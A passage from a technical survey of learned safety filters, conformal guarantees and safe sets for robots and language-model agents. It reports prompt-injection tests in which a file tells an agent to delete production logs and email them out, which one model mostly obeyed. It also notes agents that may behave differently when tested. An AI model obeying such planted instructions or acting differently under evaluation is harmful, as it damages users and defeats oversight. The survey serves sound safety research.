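Even if the encoder keeps everything relevant, its input may be wrong. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Points to Sets*, start from an estimated state with known error limits and compute a set that contains every latent state the true state could have. The set is a zonotope, a shape with a centre c and a list of vectors gⱼ along which it extends in both directions. For a linear certificate φ(z) = w·z + b, the lowest value anywhere in the set is

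w·c + b − Σ |w·gⱼ|.

The filter uses this lowest value instead of the value at the centre. Each nonlinear layer of the encoder enlarges the set slightly, but the set always contains every possible latent state. The whole calculation takes less than a millisecond per control step.

In simulation, a quadrotor had to carry a hanging load through a gate 1.2 m wide. The system has 16 state variables, which the encoder reduced to eight. The quadrotor got through in all five test scenarios when the filter used the set-based check, in two when it subtracted a fixed margin, and in one when it checked only the estimated state.

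The fixed margin failed because the margin needed varies. The average gap between the value at the centre and the lowest value was 12 times as large for vertical clearance as for the swing of the load. In 4.1% of all evaluations, the value at the centre indicated safety while the lowest value did not.

However, the proof doesn't cover this quadrotor. The latent model's largest error was 2.46, and after Wu and colleagues subtracted its effect, the guaranteed margins for all three certificates were negative. They attribute most of the error to extreme swings of the load near the edge of the training data.

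A set of this kind also can't reveal a fiber defect. If the encoder drops x₂, it also drops any uncertainty about x₂, so the latent set looks as precise as if x₂ were known. Wu and colleagues reduced this danger by training the encoder on hand-written safety measures computed from the true state, such as the clearance to the gate.

### Including the whole fiber

Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025), in *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, build the fiber into the dynamics. Real states that share a latent state can move to different places, so one latent state can have many successors:

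g(z) = { E(f(x)) : E(x) = z }.

This resembles the set F(x, u) in the robust computations for known bounds, except that the uncertainty comes from the encoder. To learn g, Reed and colleagues fit a Gaussian process with an extra input for the position within the fiber. They let this input take all its possible values and widen the resulting set of predictions by an error bound.

Next, they divide the latent space into cells and link each cell to every cell the system might enter next. A cell counts as unsafe if a failure state might map to it. They certify the cells from which every path reaches a goal without passing through an unsafe cell. At a chosen confidence level, every real state that maps to a certified cell then reaches the goal safely. In the two-variable system, every fiber contains a failure state, so this method would correctly certify nothing.

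The largest test used a simulated robot with a neural-network controller. The encoder reduced the robot's 26 state variables, two for position and 24 for distance readings, to two. The method certified 48% of the latent space, and building the cells and links took about 1.7 hours. Near one obstacle, a safe run and an unsafe run began in the same cell, so no sound method could certify that cell.

The guarantee requires the encoder to be a convex function, which limits what it can represent. The method assumes that the full state is observable and free of noise, and it checks an existing controller but does not design a new one. Its error bound also depends on a smoothness constant, as in safe exploration.

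*Pixels to Proofs* does not need true states during planning. It uses conformal prediction to set one threshold for the latent model's prediction error and another for a classifier that recognises violations. For a 20-step plan, it keeps the total risk of a prediction error outside its bounds at 5% by allowing 0.25% per step, which requires at least 399 calibration transitions. It sets the classifier's threshold using images that show a violation. When the representation lacks information, calibration makes the planner more cautious, provided that the errors and images met in use are exchangeable with those in the calibration data.

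## Where do the guarantees fail when deployment differs from training?

The guarantees fail when a shift breaks an assumption of the proof without changing anything the filter measures. Some filters respond to unfamiliar states, others to errors in the learned safety values or in the world model's predictions. In tests they prevented many failures, but each can miss some kinds of shift. The theorems behind them limit the average rate of wrong predictions or the risk over one short plan, but not the chance that a robot ever fails.

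### Which assumption each shift breaks

Distribution shifts differ in the assumption they break:

- **Changed dynamics.** The same action has a different effect, as when a car drives onto ice. The model error then exceeds the bounds that the proof assumed.
- **Changed or delayed observations.** If camera images arrive late, the controller acts on an old state, while the proof assumes that it knows the current one.
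- **Changed failures.** The failure set that the filter learned is incomplete. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a world model on images of a car that never entered a certain forbidden zone. When the model had to predict a path into the zone, the predicted car jumped to a safe place elsewhere.
- **Filter-induced shift.** A filter overrides actions, so the robot reaches states that are rare in the recordings. This can break exchangeability, and with it the conformal thresholds, even if nothing else has changed.

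### Staying close to the training data

An early response was to keep the system in states like those in its training data. Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues did this in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (2023), using only recordings of safe behaviour. They trained a network to estimate how likely each action was in the recordings. For each action the network rated unlikely, they predicted the next latent state and treated it as unsafe. They then trained a barrier function to be positive on the recorded states and negative on the predicted ones.

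The experiments used a simulated robot in a room with an obstacle and a simulated car in a corridor. The method was compared with one filter that blocked unlikely actions and another that blocked actions on which an ensemble of models disagreed. The table shows the share of time spent in collision or, for the robot, outside the room, with the two comparison filters at their best settings.

| Filter | Robot in a room | Car in a corridor |
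|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 81.0% |
| Blocks actions with high ensemble disagreement | 42.9% | 78.6% |
| Blocks unlikely actions | 2.5% | 8.8% |
| Barrier function | 0.3% | 1.6% |

The comparison filters check only the next action, and an action can look normal while leading towards a state with no familiar way out. The barrier function is trained to avoid such states. But Castañeda and colleagues enforce its conditions only at the training samples, so they cannot guarantee that the system stays near the data. The method also rejects harmless states that are missing from the recordings.

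### Treating unfamiliar states as failures

Seo and colleagues combine this idea with the latent reachability filter of Nakamura and colleagues. Their method, UNISafe, adds unfamiliar predictions to the failure set. It trains K networks to predict the next latent state, each giving a probability distribution pₖ, and measures their disagreement as

u = H( average of the pₖ ) − average of the H(pₖ),

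where H is an entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. If all the networks predict the same distribution, u is zero however wide that distribution is. The measure therefore ignores randomness that the networks agree on and responds only to a lack of knowledge. The margin to failure becomes

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

where ℓ is the usual failure classifier, ε is a threshold and κ is a positive scaling constant. The value function learned from this margin steers the robot away from known failures and from states where the networks disagree.

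Seo and colleagues set ε by conformal prediction on whole recordings. With a chosen probability, the disagreement in a new recording from the same source stays below ε at nearly every step. This limits false alarms but not the number of unfamiliar transitions the filter misses, because the calibration data contain no such transitions.

The choice of the threshold ε matters a great deal. In a car simulation where the training data contained no failures, the value function detected 95% of unsafe states at the calibrated threshold, but only 43% when Seo and colleagues raised it by 0.3.

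In another simulation, a robot arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three without toppling the top one. Each filter was tested on 1,000 random starting positions.

| What the filter avoids | Failed | Ran out of time | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no filter) | 41% | 1% | 58% |
| Known failures | 30% | 1% | 68% |
| Unfamiliar states, after training on successes only | 28% | 1% | 71% |
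| Both (UNISafe) | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| Both, with a measure that also counts randomness | 18% | 28% | 54% |

UNISafe cut failures by a third compared with the filter for known failures, but one run in five still failed. With a cruder measure of disagreement (last row), the robot failed slightly less often but ran out of time in more than a quarter of the runs.

Seo and colleagues assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbance or visual distraction appears during operation. Many of the shifts listed above violate that assumption.

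### Why an ensemble can agree and be wrong

UNISafe depends on the networks disagreeing when the world model is wrong. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found that this often doesn't happen in long imagined rollouts. They trained recurrent world models on four simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged figure run, and had each model predict 50 steps. They then ran the same actions in the simulator and compared the predicted body positions with the simulated ones.

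The position errors grew during the rollouts, but the disagreement among five networks didn't grow with them. The disagreement began high in rollouts from unfamiliar starting states, then soon fell to the level seen from familiar ones. Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor effect, in which the imagined states drift back towards regions with plenty of training data, where the networks agree about what happens next even though the real system is in a different state. They also examined an ensemble that predicts positions and velocities directly, without a latent state. Its predictions from an unfamiliar start became unstable and its disagreement stayed high, so the error was easy to notice.

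The world models also predicted higher rewards than the simulator gave. Safety values learned from such rollouts could be too high for the same reason, though Berger and colleagues did not measure safety. They suspect the problem comes from how these world models are built, and that better uncertainty estimates alone can't fix it.

Disagreement was still informative about single steps near the start. UNISafe scores every imagined transition, so it may catch the step at which a prediction jumps back to familiar states, but it cannot catch a transition that looks familiar from the outset.

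### Thresholds that adapt during use

Another response is to keep adjusting a threshold as errors appear. Ordinary conformal prediction fixes its threshold once, for a target miss rate α. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace α by a working rate αₜ that changes at every step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the latest score exceeded the threshold (a miss) and 0 otherwise, and λ is the step size. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.04, which raises the next threshold. Each step without a miss raises the rate by 0.01. Starting from 0.2, five misses in a row bring the rate to zero, and the threshold becomes infinite.

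Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on forecasts of how much share prices would fluctuate. During the 2008 financial crisis, ranges with a constant working rate missed the fluctuations of the mortgage company Fannie Mae far too often, even though their threshold was recalculated each day from the previous 1,250 trading days. The adaptive ranges kept their coverage close to the 90% target.

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, apply the rule to a latent safety filter and call the method ACoFi. Their score measures how far the learned value turned out to be too high:

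sₜ = max{ Q(zₜ, aₜ) − Rₜ, 0 }.

Q(zₜ, aₜ) is the value estimated before the action. Rₜ is the right-hand side of the discounted safety Bellman equation, computed after the next observation arrives. If recent estimates were too high, the threshold rises, so the task controller's next action needs a higher value to pass.

One test of ACoFi used a simulated car that had to reach goals among obstacles using only camera images. Without a filter, the car spent an average of 287 out of 1,000 steps in states with an unsafe learned value. A fixed threshold reduced this to 140, and ACoFi with a 10% target reduced it to 20. The number of goals reached fell from 5.9 without a filter to 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 0.8 with ACoFi, so most of the loss came from using any filter. These counts of unsafe steps come from the learned value function whose errors ACoFi is meant to correct, so they don't show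 how often the car was actually in danger.

### The slippery car

In *When World Models Lie*, John Cao and Somil Bansal tested how these filters handle a change in dynamics. They trained a world model on 1,500 recordings of a simulated car, then added a slippery region where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training, with an obstacle ahead.

The car crashed with a fixed-threshold filter, with UNISafe and with ACoFi. The ensemble disagreement that UNISafe uses stayed below its alarm threshold until the collision, and it was about the same inside and outside the slippery region at every plotted position and heading. The networks had all learned from data recorded at the old speed, so nothing in their training would make their predictions differ at the new one. This failure differs from the attractor effect because the error began with a single step.

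ACoFi's score compares the learned value of one state with a target computed from the learned value of the next. The score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the region because both values came from the same wrong model and were consistent with each other. The target rose, as if the car were getting safer.

### Taking the worst value within the observed error

Cao and Bansal measure the model error directly. At each step the world model predicts a latent state ẑₜ, and the encoder then computes zₜ from the new image. The distance between them, eₜ = ‖zₜ − ẑₜ‖, is the observed prediction error. Their filter works as follows:

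1. Add eₜ to the list of past errors.
2. Use adaptive conformal inference to turn the list into a radius q.
3. Predict the next latent state under the proposed action.
4. Search for the lowest safety value within q of that prediction.
5. Allow the action if this lowest value is above the threshold, and otherwise use the fallback policy.

A cap on the radius keeps the search from reaching latent states that don't match any real scene. The radius starts at the cap, so the filter is most conservative when it has few measurements.

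The prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the slippery region. The radius grew, the lowest value fell, and the fallback policy steered the car past the obstacle.

This only works for shifts that cause prediction errors. If the encoder drops a variable that matters for safety, the predictions can be exactly right while the system fails, as in the two-variable system of Mootz and colleagues. The same can happen when the failure set changes. Suppose touching a vase was labeled harmless in the training data, but the owner now forbids it. The world model predicts the arm's path correctly, so the prediction error stays small, and the value function still rates the contact as safe.

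The filter also reacts only after an error occurs, which is too late for a car already at the edge of the safe set. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the method is reactive and gives no formal safety guarantee.

### Tests on robot arms

Cao and Bansal next compared the filters on a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. With no added shift, their filter had the fewest failures. They then created two mismatches by changing the time step of the world model and by delaying the images by up to four steps. Their filter still completed the task most often and failed much less often than ACoFi or the fixed-threshold filter.

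UNISafe had the fewest failures under these shifts, but the arm often stalled because the ensemble disagreement kept crossing the alarm threshold, which triggered the fallback policy. That policy often couldn't bring the arm back to a familiar state, so the task never resumed. The disagreement measure was too high for the arm, although it had been too low for the slippery car. Cao and Bansal suggest that the arm's richer images, larger range of actions and frequent contacts made disagreement more likely.

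Their own filter also left more runs unfinished under the shifts. They attribute this to the task controller, which had not learned to continue after an interruption, and argue that an unfinished run is better than an irreversible failure.

On a real arm, the task was to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed recorded movements, half of which had originally missed the bin, and counted how many of these misses each filter prevented. They made 480 runs in all, under three conditions:

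- In familiar conditions, all the filters prevented a significant number of failures.
- When the recorded movement jerked the tomato out of the pan, their filter and UNISafe still prevented many failures, while ACoFi and the fixed-threshold filter prevented few.
- When the images arrived ten steps late, which is two thirds of a second, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the next best.

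Delayed images are hard for UNISafe to detect because they still resemble the training images. In the run that Cao and Bansal show in detail, ensemble disagreement stayed below the alarm threshold even though prediction error was high throughout. The replays could not show the stalling seen in simulation because the recorded movement continued regardless of what the filter did.

### What the adaptive theorem bounds

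Adaptive conformal inference comes with a theorem that holds for any sequence of data, with no assumption of exchangeability. After T steps,

| (share of misses) − α | ≤ ( max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + λ ) / (λT),

where α₁ is the working rate at the start. The proof by Gibbs and Candès is short. If αₜ falls below zero, the threshold is infinite, so no miss can occur and αₜ rises again. If αₜ exceeds one, a miss is certain and αₜ falls. It therefore always stays between −λ and 1 + λ. Adding up the updates shows that αₜ has moved in total by λT times the difference between α and the share of misses. Since αₜ can't have moved far, that difference must be small when T is large.

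Both ACoFi and the filter of Cao and Bansal were tested with α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05. If α₁ is also 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.85/(0.05T), or 17/T. The prediction error may then exceed its radius in this share of the steps:

| Steps | Largest share of misses |
|---|---|
| 21 or fewer | no limit |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 21.7% |

At the real arm's 15 steps per second, the theorem says nothing about the first 1.4 seconds.

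Capping the radius weakens the bound further, because an error can also exceed the cap. Cao and Bansal therefore add a term for the cap, which they calibrate on recorded runs. With their settings for the real arm, the bound guarantees with only 75% probability that errors exceed the radius in at most 62% of 100 steps. The capped version also requires exchangeability again, so the new run has to resemble the calibration runs.

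*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the adaptive guarantee weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the data stream. An average may be enough for someone who makes a new forecast every day. But a robot can crash after a few misses that hardly change the average, and the crash may end the data stream.

The theorem also covers prediction errors rather than failures. A large error far from any hazard does no harm, and a crash can follow even an error within the radius if the value function is wrong about every latent state in the search region. ACoFi's version of the theorem has a similar gap because it only limits how often the next learned value falls below a predicted lower bound, which Huriot and colleagues call a soft guarantee.

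### How small risks add up

A limit on each action separately leaves a similar problem. In the maze experiment of Mootz and colleagues, each filter aimed to accept at most 2% of hazardous actions, and a run could last 60 actions. If a planner proposed 60 hazardous actions and the misses were independent, the chance of at least one miss would be

1 − 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 70%.

This is a bad case, since most proposals aren't hazardous. About 17% of the random actions in the recordings were hazardous. At that rate, a run of 60 actions contains about ten hazards, and the chance of missing at least one is 18%. Misses are also unlikely to be independent, because a filter that overlooks the block in one image will probably overlook it in the next. The misses would therefore be concentrated in fewer runs.

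Even if the hazards are not independent, an engineer can still add up their risks. To keep the total for 60 hazards below 5%, each may have a miss rate of at most 0.083%. Conformal prediction then needs at least 1,199 recorded hazards for calibration, about twice the 598 that Mootz and colleagues had.

A stricter limit on the miss rate also blocks more safe actions. Lowering the miss rate from 2% to 0.2% raised the share of safe actions refused from 16% to 28% for the filter with a separate safety encoder, and from 30% to 67% for the filter on the planner's latent state. Even at 0.2%, sixty independent hazards would give an 11% chance of at least one miss.

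### A guarantee for a whole plan

*Pixels to Proofs* builds this addition into its planner by dividing the permitted risk among the steps of a plan. Around the planned path, the planner computes a tube, which is a set of possible latent states for each step. It accepts a plan only if the whole tube avoids the states that a classifier marks as violations. The theorem says that the latent state stays inside the tube for all T steps with probability at least 1 − δ, under three conditions:

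- At each step, the prediction error in the real run is exchangeable with the errors in the calibration data.
- The error bounds that the planner computed along its planned path also cover the states the robot actually reaches.
- The controller keeps the latent state in the tube for every error within the bounds. The planner ensures this for a linear approximation of the latent model.

The theorem concerns latent states, so the classifier must also correctly identify which of them are violations. The theorem also covers only one plan. If each 20-step plan has a 5% risk of a violation, the total risk over four consecutive plans can reach 20%.

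To make the first condition more plausible, the planner also keeps the tube inside a region that contains most of the calibration data. The experiments separate the effect of this rule from that of the tube. In one simulated task, an arm had to carry a cube without lifting its gripper above 9 cm. In another, two arms had to move a rope around an obstacle. The table shows the share of runs without a violation.

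| Method | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|
| Full planner | 94% | 100% |
| No tube, but path kept near the data | 31% | 69% |
| No tube, path not kept near the data | 25% | 78% |
| Latent reachability filter | 0% | 37% |

Keeping the path near the data made little difference by itself, and on the rope task the runs with this rule were slightly less safe. Most of the improvement came from the tube, which allows for model error. The full planner was tested on 35 start-goal pairs per task, all within the range of conditions it was built for, so these results don't show how it performs outside that range.

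### The shift a filter causes

Exchangeability is hard to preserve because a filter or planner changes which states the robot reaches. In their car experiment, for example, Huriot and colleagues trained the world model and the value function on recordings of the unfiltered task controller. With a filter on, the car spent over 40% of its time under the fallback policy and probably reached states different from those in the recordings. The researchers observed errors in the learned values there, although the simulator's dynamics had not changed.

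Calibration data can also differ from what the agent meets in deployment. Cao and Bansal note that filtering can break the exchangeability their theorem needs if the calibration runs contain no recovery movements. Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random actions and leave the extension to a planner's actions for future work. *Pixels to Proofs* uses recordings with varied starts and goals, which makes exchangeability more plausible but doesn't ensure it.

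An engineer can record new calibration runs with the filter switched on. But the new data lead to a new threshold, so the filter intervenes at different times and the robot's path changes again. The guarantee would apply to the final filter only if the last calibration runs came from a system that behaves the same way as the robot does with that filter.

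## Can a safe set be computed for a language-model agent acting in the world?

A safe set can be computed for narrow tasks. If an engineer can describe the task with a few yes-or-no facts and list the possible results of each action, and if stopping is always safe, a program can use logs to work out which actions to block and prove a limit on the risk. For tasks where stopping isn't always safe, such as driving, researchers have trained approximate safe sets that prevent many failures, but no one has proved a limit on the risk that remains.

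### The context and the world

A language-model agent is a program that sends text to a language model, reads an action from the reply, carries it out, adds the result to the text and repeats. This text, called the context, contains the user's request, the earlier actions and whatever the tools returned. If the model's weights are fixed, the context determines the probability of every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so the context is the model's complete state.

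The context captures only part of the state of the system that the engineer wants to keep safe. That system also includes a bank account, a set of files or a road, and the context can describe these incompletely or even wrongly. Anthropic reported four incidents in cybersecurity tests in which the context described a simulation without internet access, although a configuration mistake had connected its model Claude to the open internet. A sealed simulation and the real network can produce the same opening context, so they belong to the same fiber, and an attack that is harmless in the simulation harms real people on the network.

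The context changes in a simple way, because the program only adds text to it. The unknown dynamics are those of the world, which determines what the tools return. But there are far too many possible contexts to put on a grid. With the Llama 3 vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, there are about 10²⁵⁵⁴ different texts of 500 tokens. Once a task needs more text than the model's maximum context length allows, the program has to drop or summarise older text, so a spending limit that the user mentioned early on can become hidden state.

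### A safe set of contexts

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, describe the agent as a POMDP. The failure margin l(s) depends on the state s of the world and not on the agent's words, so for a shopping assistant it could be the money left in the account. A latent state z encodes the last H observations and actions, where H can be as long as the context allows. The maximal latent safe set contains every z₀ from which

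some policy keeps D(zₜ) outside the failure set at every time t ≥ 0.

The decoder D turns a latent state z into a state of the world. Pandya and colleagues assume that D returns a single state, so at the fork with the fallen tree its output would have to show one particular branch as blocked. They note that a cautious version would have D return every state compatible with z and require all of them to avoid failure, which amounts to a safe set of information sets.

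Training doesn't need the decoder, because a simulator supplies the margin of the true state. The network then learns an average over all the world states that produce the same context. This average can hide rare disasters, as it can in the filters built on world models. The driving test below doesn't show how serious this problem is, because its text lists the car's position and heading and the distances to all obstacles.

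### Refusal as a fallback

Most guardrails for language models block text they classify as harmful. If an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle at speed, blocking its output leaves the car on course for a crash. Refusal is a fallback policy, and it works only in states where doing nothing is safe.

ReGuard, a guardrail from Pandya and colleagues, uses one network to learn both when to intervene and what to do instead. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, so that its score for each possible token became a safety value Q(z, a). The guardrail uses the sign of this value to decide whether to accept an action, and its fallback is the action with the highest value. To keep the output readable, it searches for the fallback only among the original model's most likely tokens, which together account for 90% of the predicted probability. The discount factor of 0.99 applies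 each time the environment advances, not between the tokens of one answer.

For driving, the training equation includes a target as well as a failure set. With l_T positive at the target, and both margins measured in the next world state, it is

Q(z, a) = (1 − γ) min{l_T, l} + γ min{ l, max{ l_T, max over a′ of Q(z′, a′) } }.

When the only aim is to avoid failure, discounting makes states look safer than they are. Here it has the opposite effect, because min{l_T, l} never exceeds the expression that γ multiplies.

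### The driving test

The simulated car moved at constant speed past two round obstacles towards a goal, and at each step the agent chose left, right or straight on. The table shows the results when each method steered throughout.

| Method | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that sees the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard, which sees only text | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Same small model, trained on another language model's safety ratings | 44.4% | 55.6% |
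| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Learning from text instead of the true state raised the failure rate by 5.6 percentage points. The untrained models, GPT-4o (2024) and GPT-5 (August 2025), did much worse, but both are old, and GPT-5 ran with almost no reasoning. The comparison shows how much a small model can gain from this training, but not how well a current model would steer without it.

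ReGuard's monitor accepted 44% of the actions after which its fallback failed. The safety theorem for filters requires every accepted action to leave the fallback able to succeed, so these errors violate its condition. Discounting lowers the values in this test, so it can't have caused the errors, and they must come from learning. The monitor blocked only 1% of the actions from which recovery was possible.

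Pandya and colleagues then used one trained ReGuard, without changes, to protect three Llama agents of different sizes. ReGuard gave the highest success rate with all three. They also trained a monitor in the style of LlamaGuard, a widely used text classifier, to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. The monitor had the lowest failure rate, but only because its refusals ended the simulation, whereas a real car would keep moving. Its success rate was no higher than that of the unprotected agents.

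Giving this monitor a good fallback hardly helped. One fallback policy reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it steered from the start, but the monitor handed over control only when the next action would cause a crash, which was often too late to prevent it by steering. This failure is the main argument for training the monitor and the fallback together.

### A shopping cart

In the second test, the agent had to bring a shopping cart below $50 before checkout and could remove at most five items. This safe set has a formula. With k removals left, a cart is safe if its total without the k most expensive items is at most $50.

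Suppose the cart holds items at $30, $25, $20, $15, $12, $10, $10 and $8. An agent that first removes the three cheapest has two removals left and can still bring the total down to $47. If it removes the $12 item next, the lowest total it can reach with its last removal is $60. The cart is then in the backward reachable tube, although one removal remains and nothing has gone wrong at checkout yet.

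ReGuard succeeded from seven of eight starting carts. GPT-4o also succeeded from seven, without any training, and the small model on which ReGuard is based succeeded from five. With only eight carts, the 95% confidence interval for ReGuard's success rate runs from about 47% to nearly 100%, so the test gives little information about how reliable it is.

### Advice to a driver

In the third test, ReGuard could only give advice to a human driver, simulated by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Pandya and colleagues supplied the correct manoeuvre in ReGuard's prompt, so the test measured whether it could word the advice persuasively. ReGuard's interventions reduced the simulated driver's failures from 54.7% of runs to 25.4%, but it had to intervene in 62% of the steps.

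Some simulated drivers listened only to advice that sounded urgent. ReGuard gave these drivers advice at every step, but 46.5% of runs still failed, compared with 56.7% for the untrained model. A fallback that depends on someone else's cooperation can fail even when the guardrail identifies the right action.

### Which tasks meet the conditions

Pandya and colleagues give no formal guarantee. They suggest testing the finished guardrail with conformal prediction, as Lin and Bansal do for learned value functions. Such a test, like the training, requires a simulator that predicts outcomes reliably, a failure margin that it can measure and a fallback that works. Digital tasks differ widely in how far they meet these conditions:

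| Task | Simulator | Failure margin | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a cart within a budget | A copy of the shop | Money left | Remove items |
| Edit files in a sandbox | A copy of the files | Partly measurable, as files lost | Restore a saved version |
| Run a live server | A partial copy, with guessed traffic | Spare capacity | Must keep the service running |
| Send email for a user | Would have to predict how people react | No obvious scale | None once the email is sent |
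| Negotiate a contract | Would have to predict the other side | Clear for the price, unclear for other terms | Walking away, which may be the failure |

A leak of private data is a typical difficult case. It either has happened or hasn't, so the margin doesn't shrink as the leak approaches. Latent barrier filters intervened late for the same reason.

Better simulators would help with some of these tasks. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, uses anonymised conversations with an earlier model to simulate how a new one would behave in the same situations. This makes the situations realistic, but computing a safe set also requires predicting the consequences of each action, including actions that no earlier model took.

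### A certificate from tool logs

Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, obtain a proof by making the problem much smaller. They replace the context with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent is in a protected folder and whether someone has confirmed the change. Their theorem rests on four main assumptions:

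- The next facts depend only on the current facts and the action, not on anything earlier.
- Harm is permanent, so the theorem only has to limit the chance that it ever happens.
- An action called HALT, which hands control to a human, is always available and always safe.
- The environment responds in the same way whichever model chose the action.

The method computes Vₜ(s), an upper bound on the probability of harm within t steps:

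Vₜ(s) = max over permitted a of max over P in C(s, a) of Σ over s′ of P(s′) Vₜ₋₁(s′).

The first maximum here is computed for a controller that makes the worst permitted choice, whereas a safety value function is computed for one that makes the best choice. The bound therefore holds for any model behind the filter, even one that follows an attacker's instructions, and a company can replace the model without repeating the computation.

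The second maximum covers uncertainty about the environment. C(s, a) contains all outcome probabilities whose total difference from the logged frequencies is at most

β = √( (2/n) · ln( (2ᵐ − 2)R/δ ) ),

where n is the number of logged uses of the action, fixed in advance, m the number of possible outcomes, R the number of state-action pairs and δ the accepted probability that the bounds fail. With n = 4,000, m = 2, R = 100 and δ = 5%, β is 0.064. Half of that can move to the worse outcome, so a result that never appears in 4,000 uses may still have a probability of 3.2%. If an action has fewer logged uses than planned, the computation allows any probabilities at all for its listed outcomes. The engineer has to supply that list, and a missing outcome voids the guarantee.

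The program then blocks actions until the bound for the starting state is within the risk budget. It always succeeds, because blocking every action except HALT gives a risk of zero.

Baheri and Wei tested this on a simulated file system, using logs from a careful scripted agent that had never done anything dangerous. A filter that treated the logged frequencies as the true probabilities gave the unseen hazards a probability of zero and blocked nothing, and an adversarial controller then always caused harm. Their own filter blocked 4.2% of the state-action pairs, and the adversarial controller never caused harm.

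They also tested the scripted agent and three 2024 Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters, with and without this filter. In about a quarter of the runs, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. The worst controller caused harm in 84.7% of runs without the filter, but no controller caused harm in 1,050 runs with it. The largest model had obeyed the hidden instruction in 31 of 39 attacked runs, and the filter stopped every attempt without reducing the share of tasks completed. For a smaller model, task success rose from 3.3% to 38.7%, because after the filter blocked a premature change of permissions, the model went back and asked for confirmation.

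### What the yes-or-no facts leave out

The first assumption concerns hidden state, because many different situations share the same list of facts. If deleting a file is harmless when a backup exists, but the list doesn't mention backups, the logs mix harmless and harmful deletions, and their average fits neither case.

Baheri and Wei test for this by checking whether the previous state helps to predict the next one. When they removed the fact about confirmation, the test found a dependence in four of seven state-action pairs. They note that the test can show that a list of facts is inadequate, but not that it is sufficient. If history can shift the outcome probabilities by a total of at most η, the risk over T steps rises by at most Tη/2. To limit this increase to 5 percentage points over ten steps, η must be at most 0.01. The largest shift they measured with the full list was 0.08, which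 is within the range expected by chance but too large to confirm that η is small enough.

The assumption about HALT also rules out some purely digital tasks. A half-converted database, for example, may be unusable until someone finishes the conversion.

Other recent work covers parts of the problem. Doshi, Kang and Hong (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, search systematically for hazards and turn the results into enforceable rules about where data may flow and which tool calls may follow which. They don't compute reachable states, so the rules cover only the dangerous sequences the analysis found. *GenCtrl* (2026) estimates reachable sets, with error bounds from sampling, but these sets contain the outputs a user can get from a generative model in a dialogue, not their effects on the world. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey, treats the language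 model's error as a disturbance and passes the model's commands through a control barrier function. This approach suits machines with known equations and hazards that an engineer can write as physical limits.

### Robots without a safe set

Many hazards don't take that form. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that follows a collision-free path and puts a phone in water. Its benchmark, RoboRisk, measures how often language models cause harm when they control an arm, with 92 tasks in simulation and 13 on a real robot. Some instructions are dangerous in themselves. In other tasks, the danger lies in the route, appears during the movement, comes from a hidden instruction or depends on something the user said earlier, such as an allergy. Harm includes creating a danger, such as by carrying a knife over someone's hand.

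Zhu and colleagues ran each model alone and with LEASH, which adds a written safety policy and three checks. A fast decision model scores the task, each proposed action and each release or pouring movement, and blocks anything that scores too low. The table shows how often harm occurred.

| Model | Simulation, alone | Simulation, with LEASH | Real robot, alone | Real robot, with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
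| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | not tested | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Grok 4.7 | not tested | not tested | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

LEASH also increased the share of tasks that each model completed safely. But it isn't based on a safe set, because its checks score one step at a time and don't compute whether a safe way to continue will remain. After a rejection, the same language model has to generate a better step, so there is no tested fallback. Zero harm in 13 runs is compatible with a true harm rate of up to about 21%.

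Models were less cautious in other tests. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), three models that controlled a robot arm through a coding tool refused none of 36 tasks, and attacks succeeded in 72% to 94% of cases. The stronger models reached unsafe states more often, whereas in RoboRisk the strongest models were among the safest. This may be partly because weak models in RoboRisk caused harm through clumsy movements, while more capable models are better at completing dangerous tasks. *Inspect Robots* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and for some instructions that could start a fire, no model refused more than 5% of the time.

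### When the agent behaves differently in tests

An engineer who can't prove a bound might use conformal prediction to calibrate a filter on test runs of the agent. This method requires the agent's behaviour in tests to be exchangeable with its behaviour in use, and several findings cast doubt on that.

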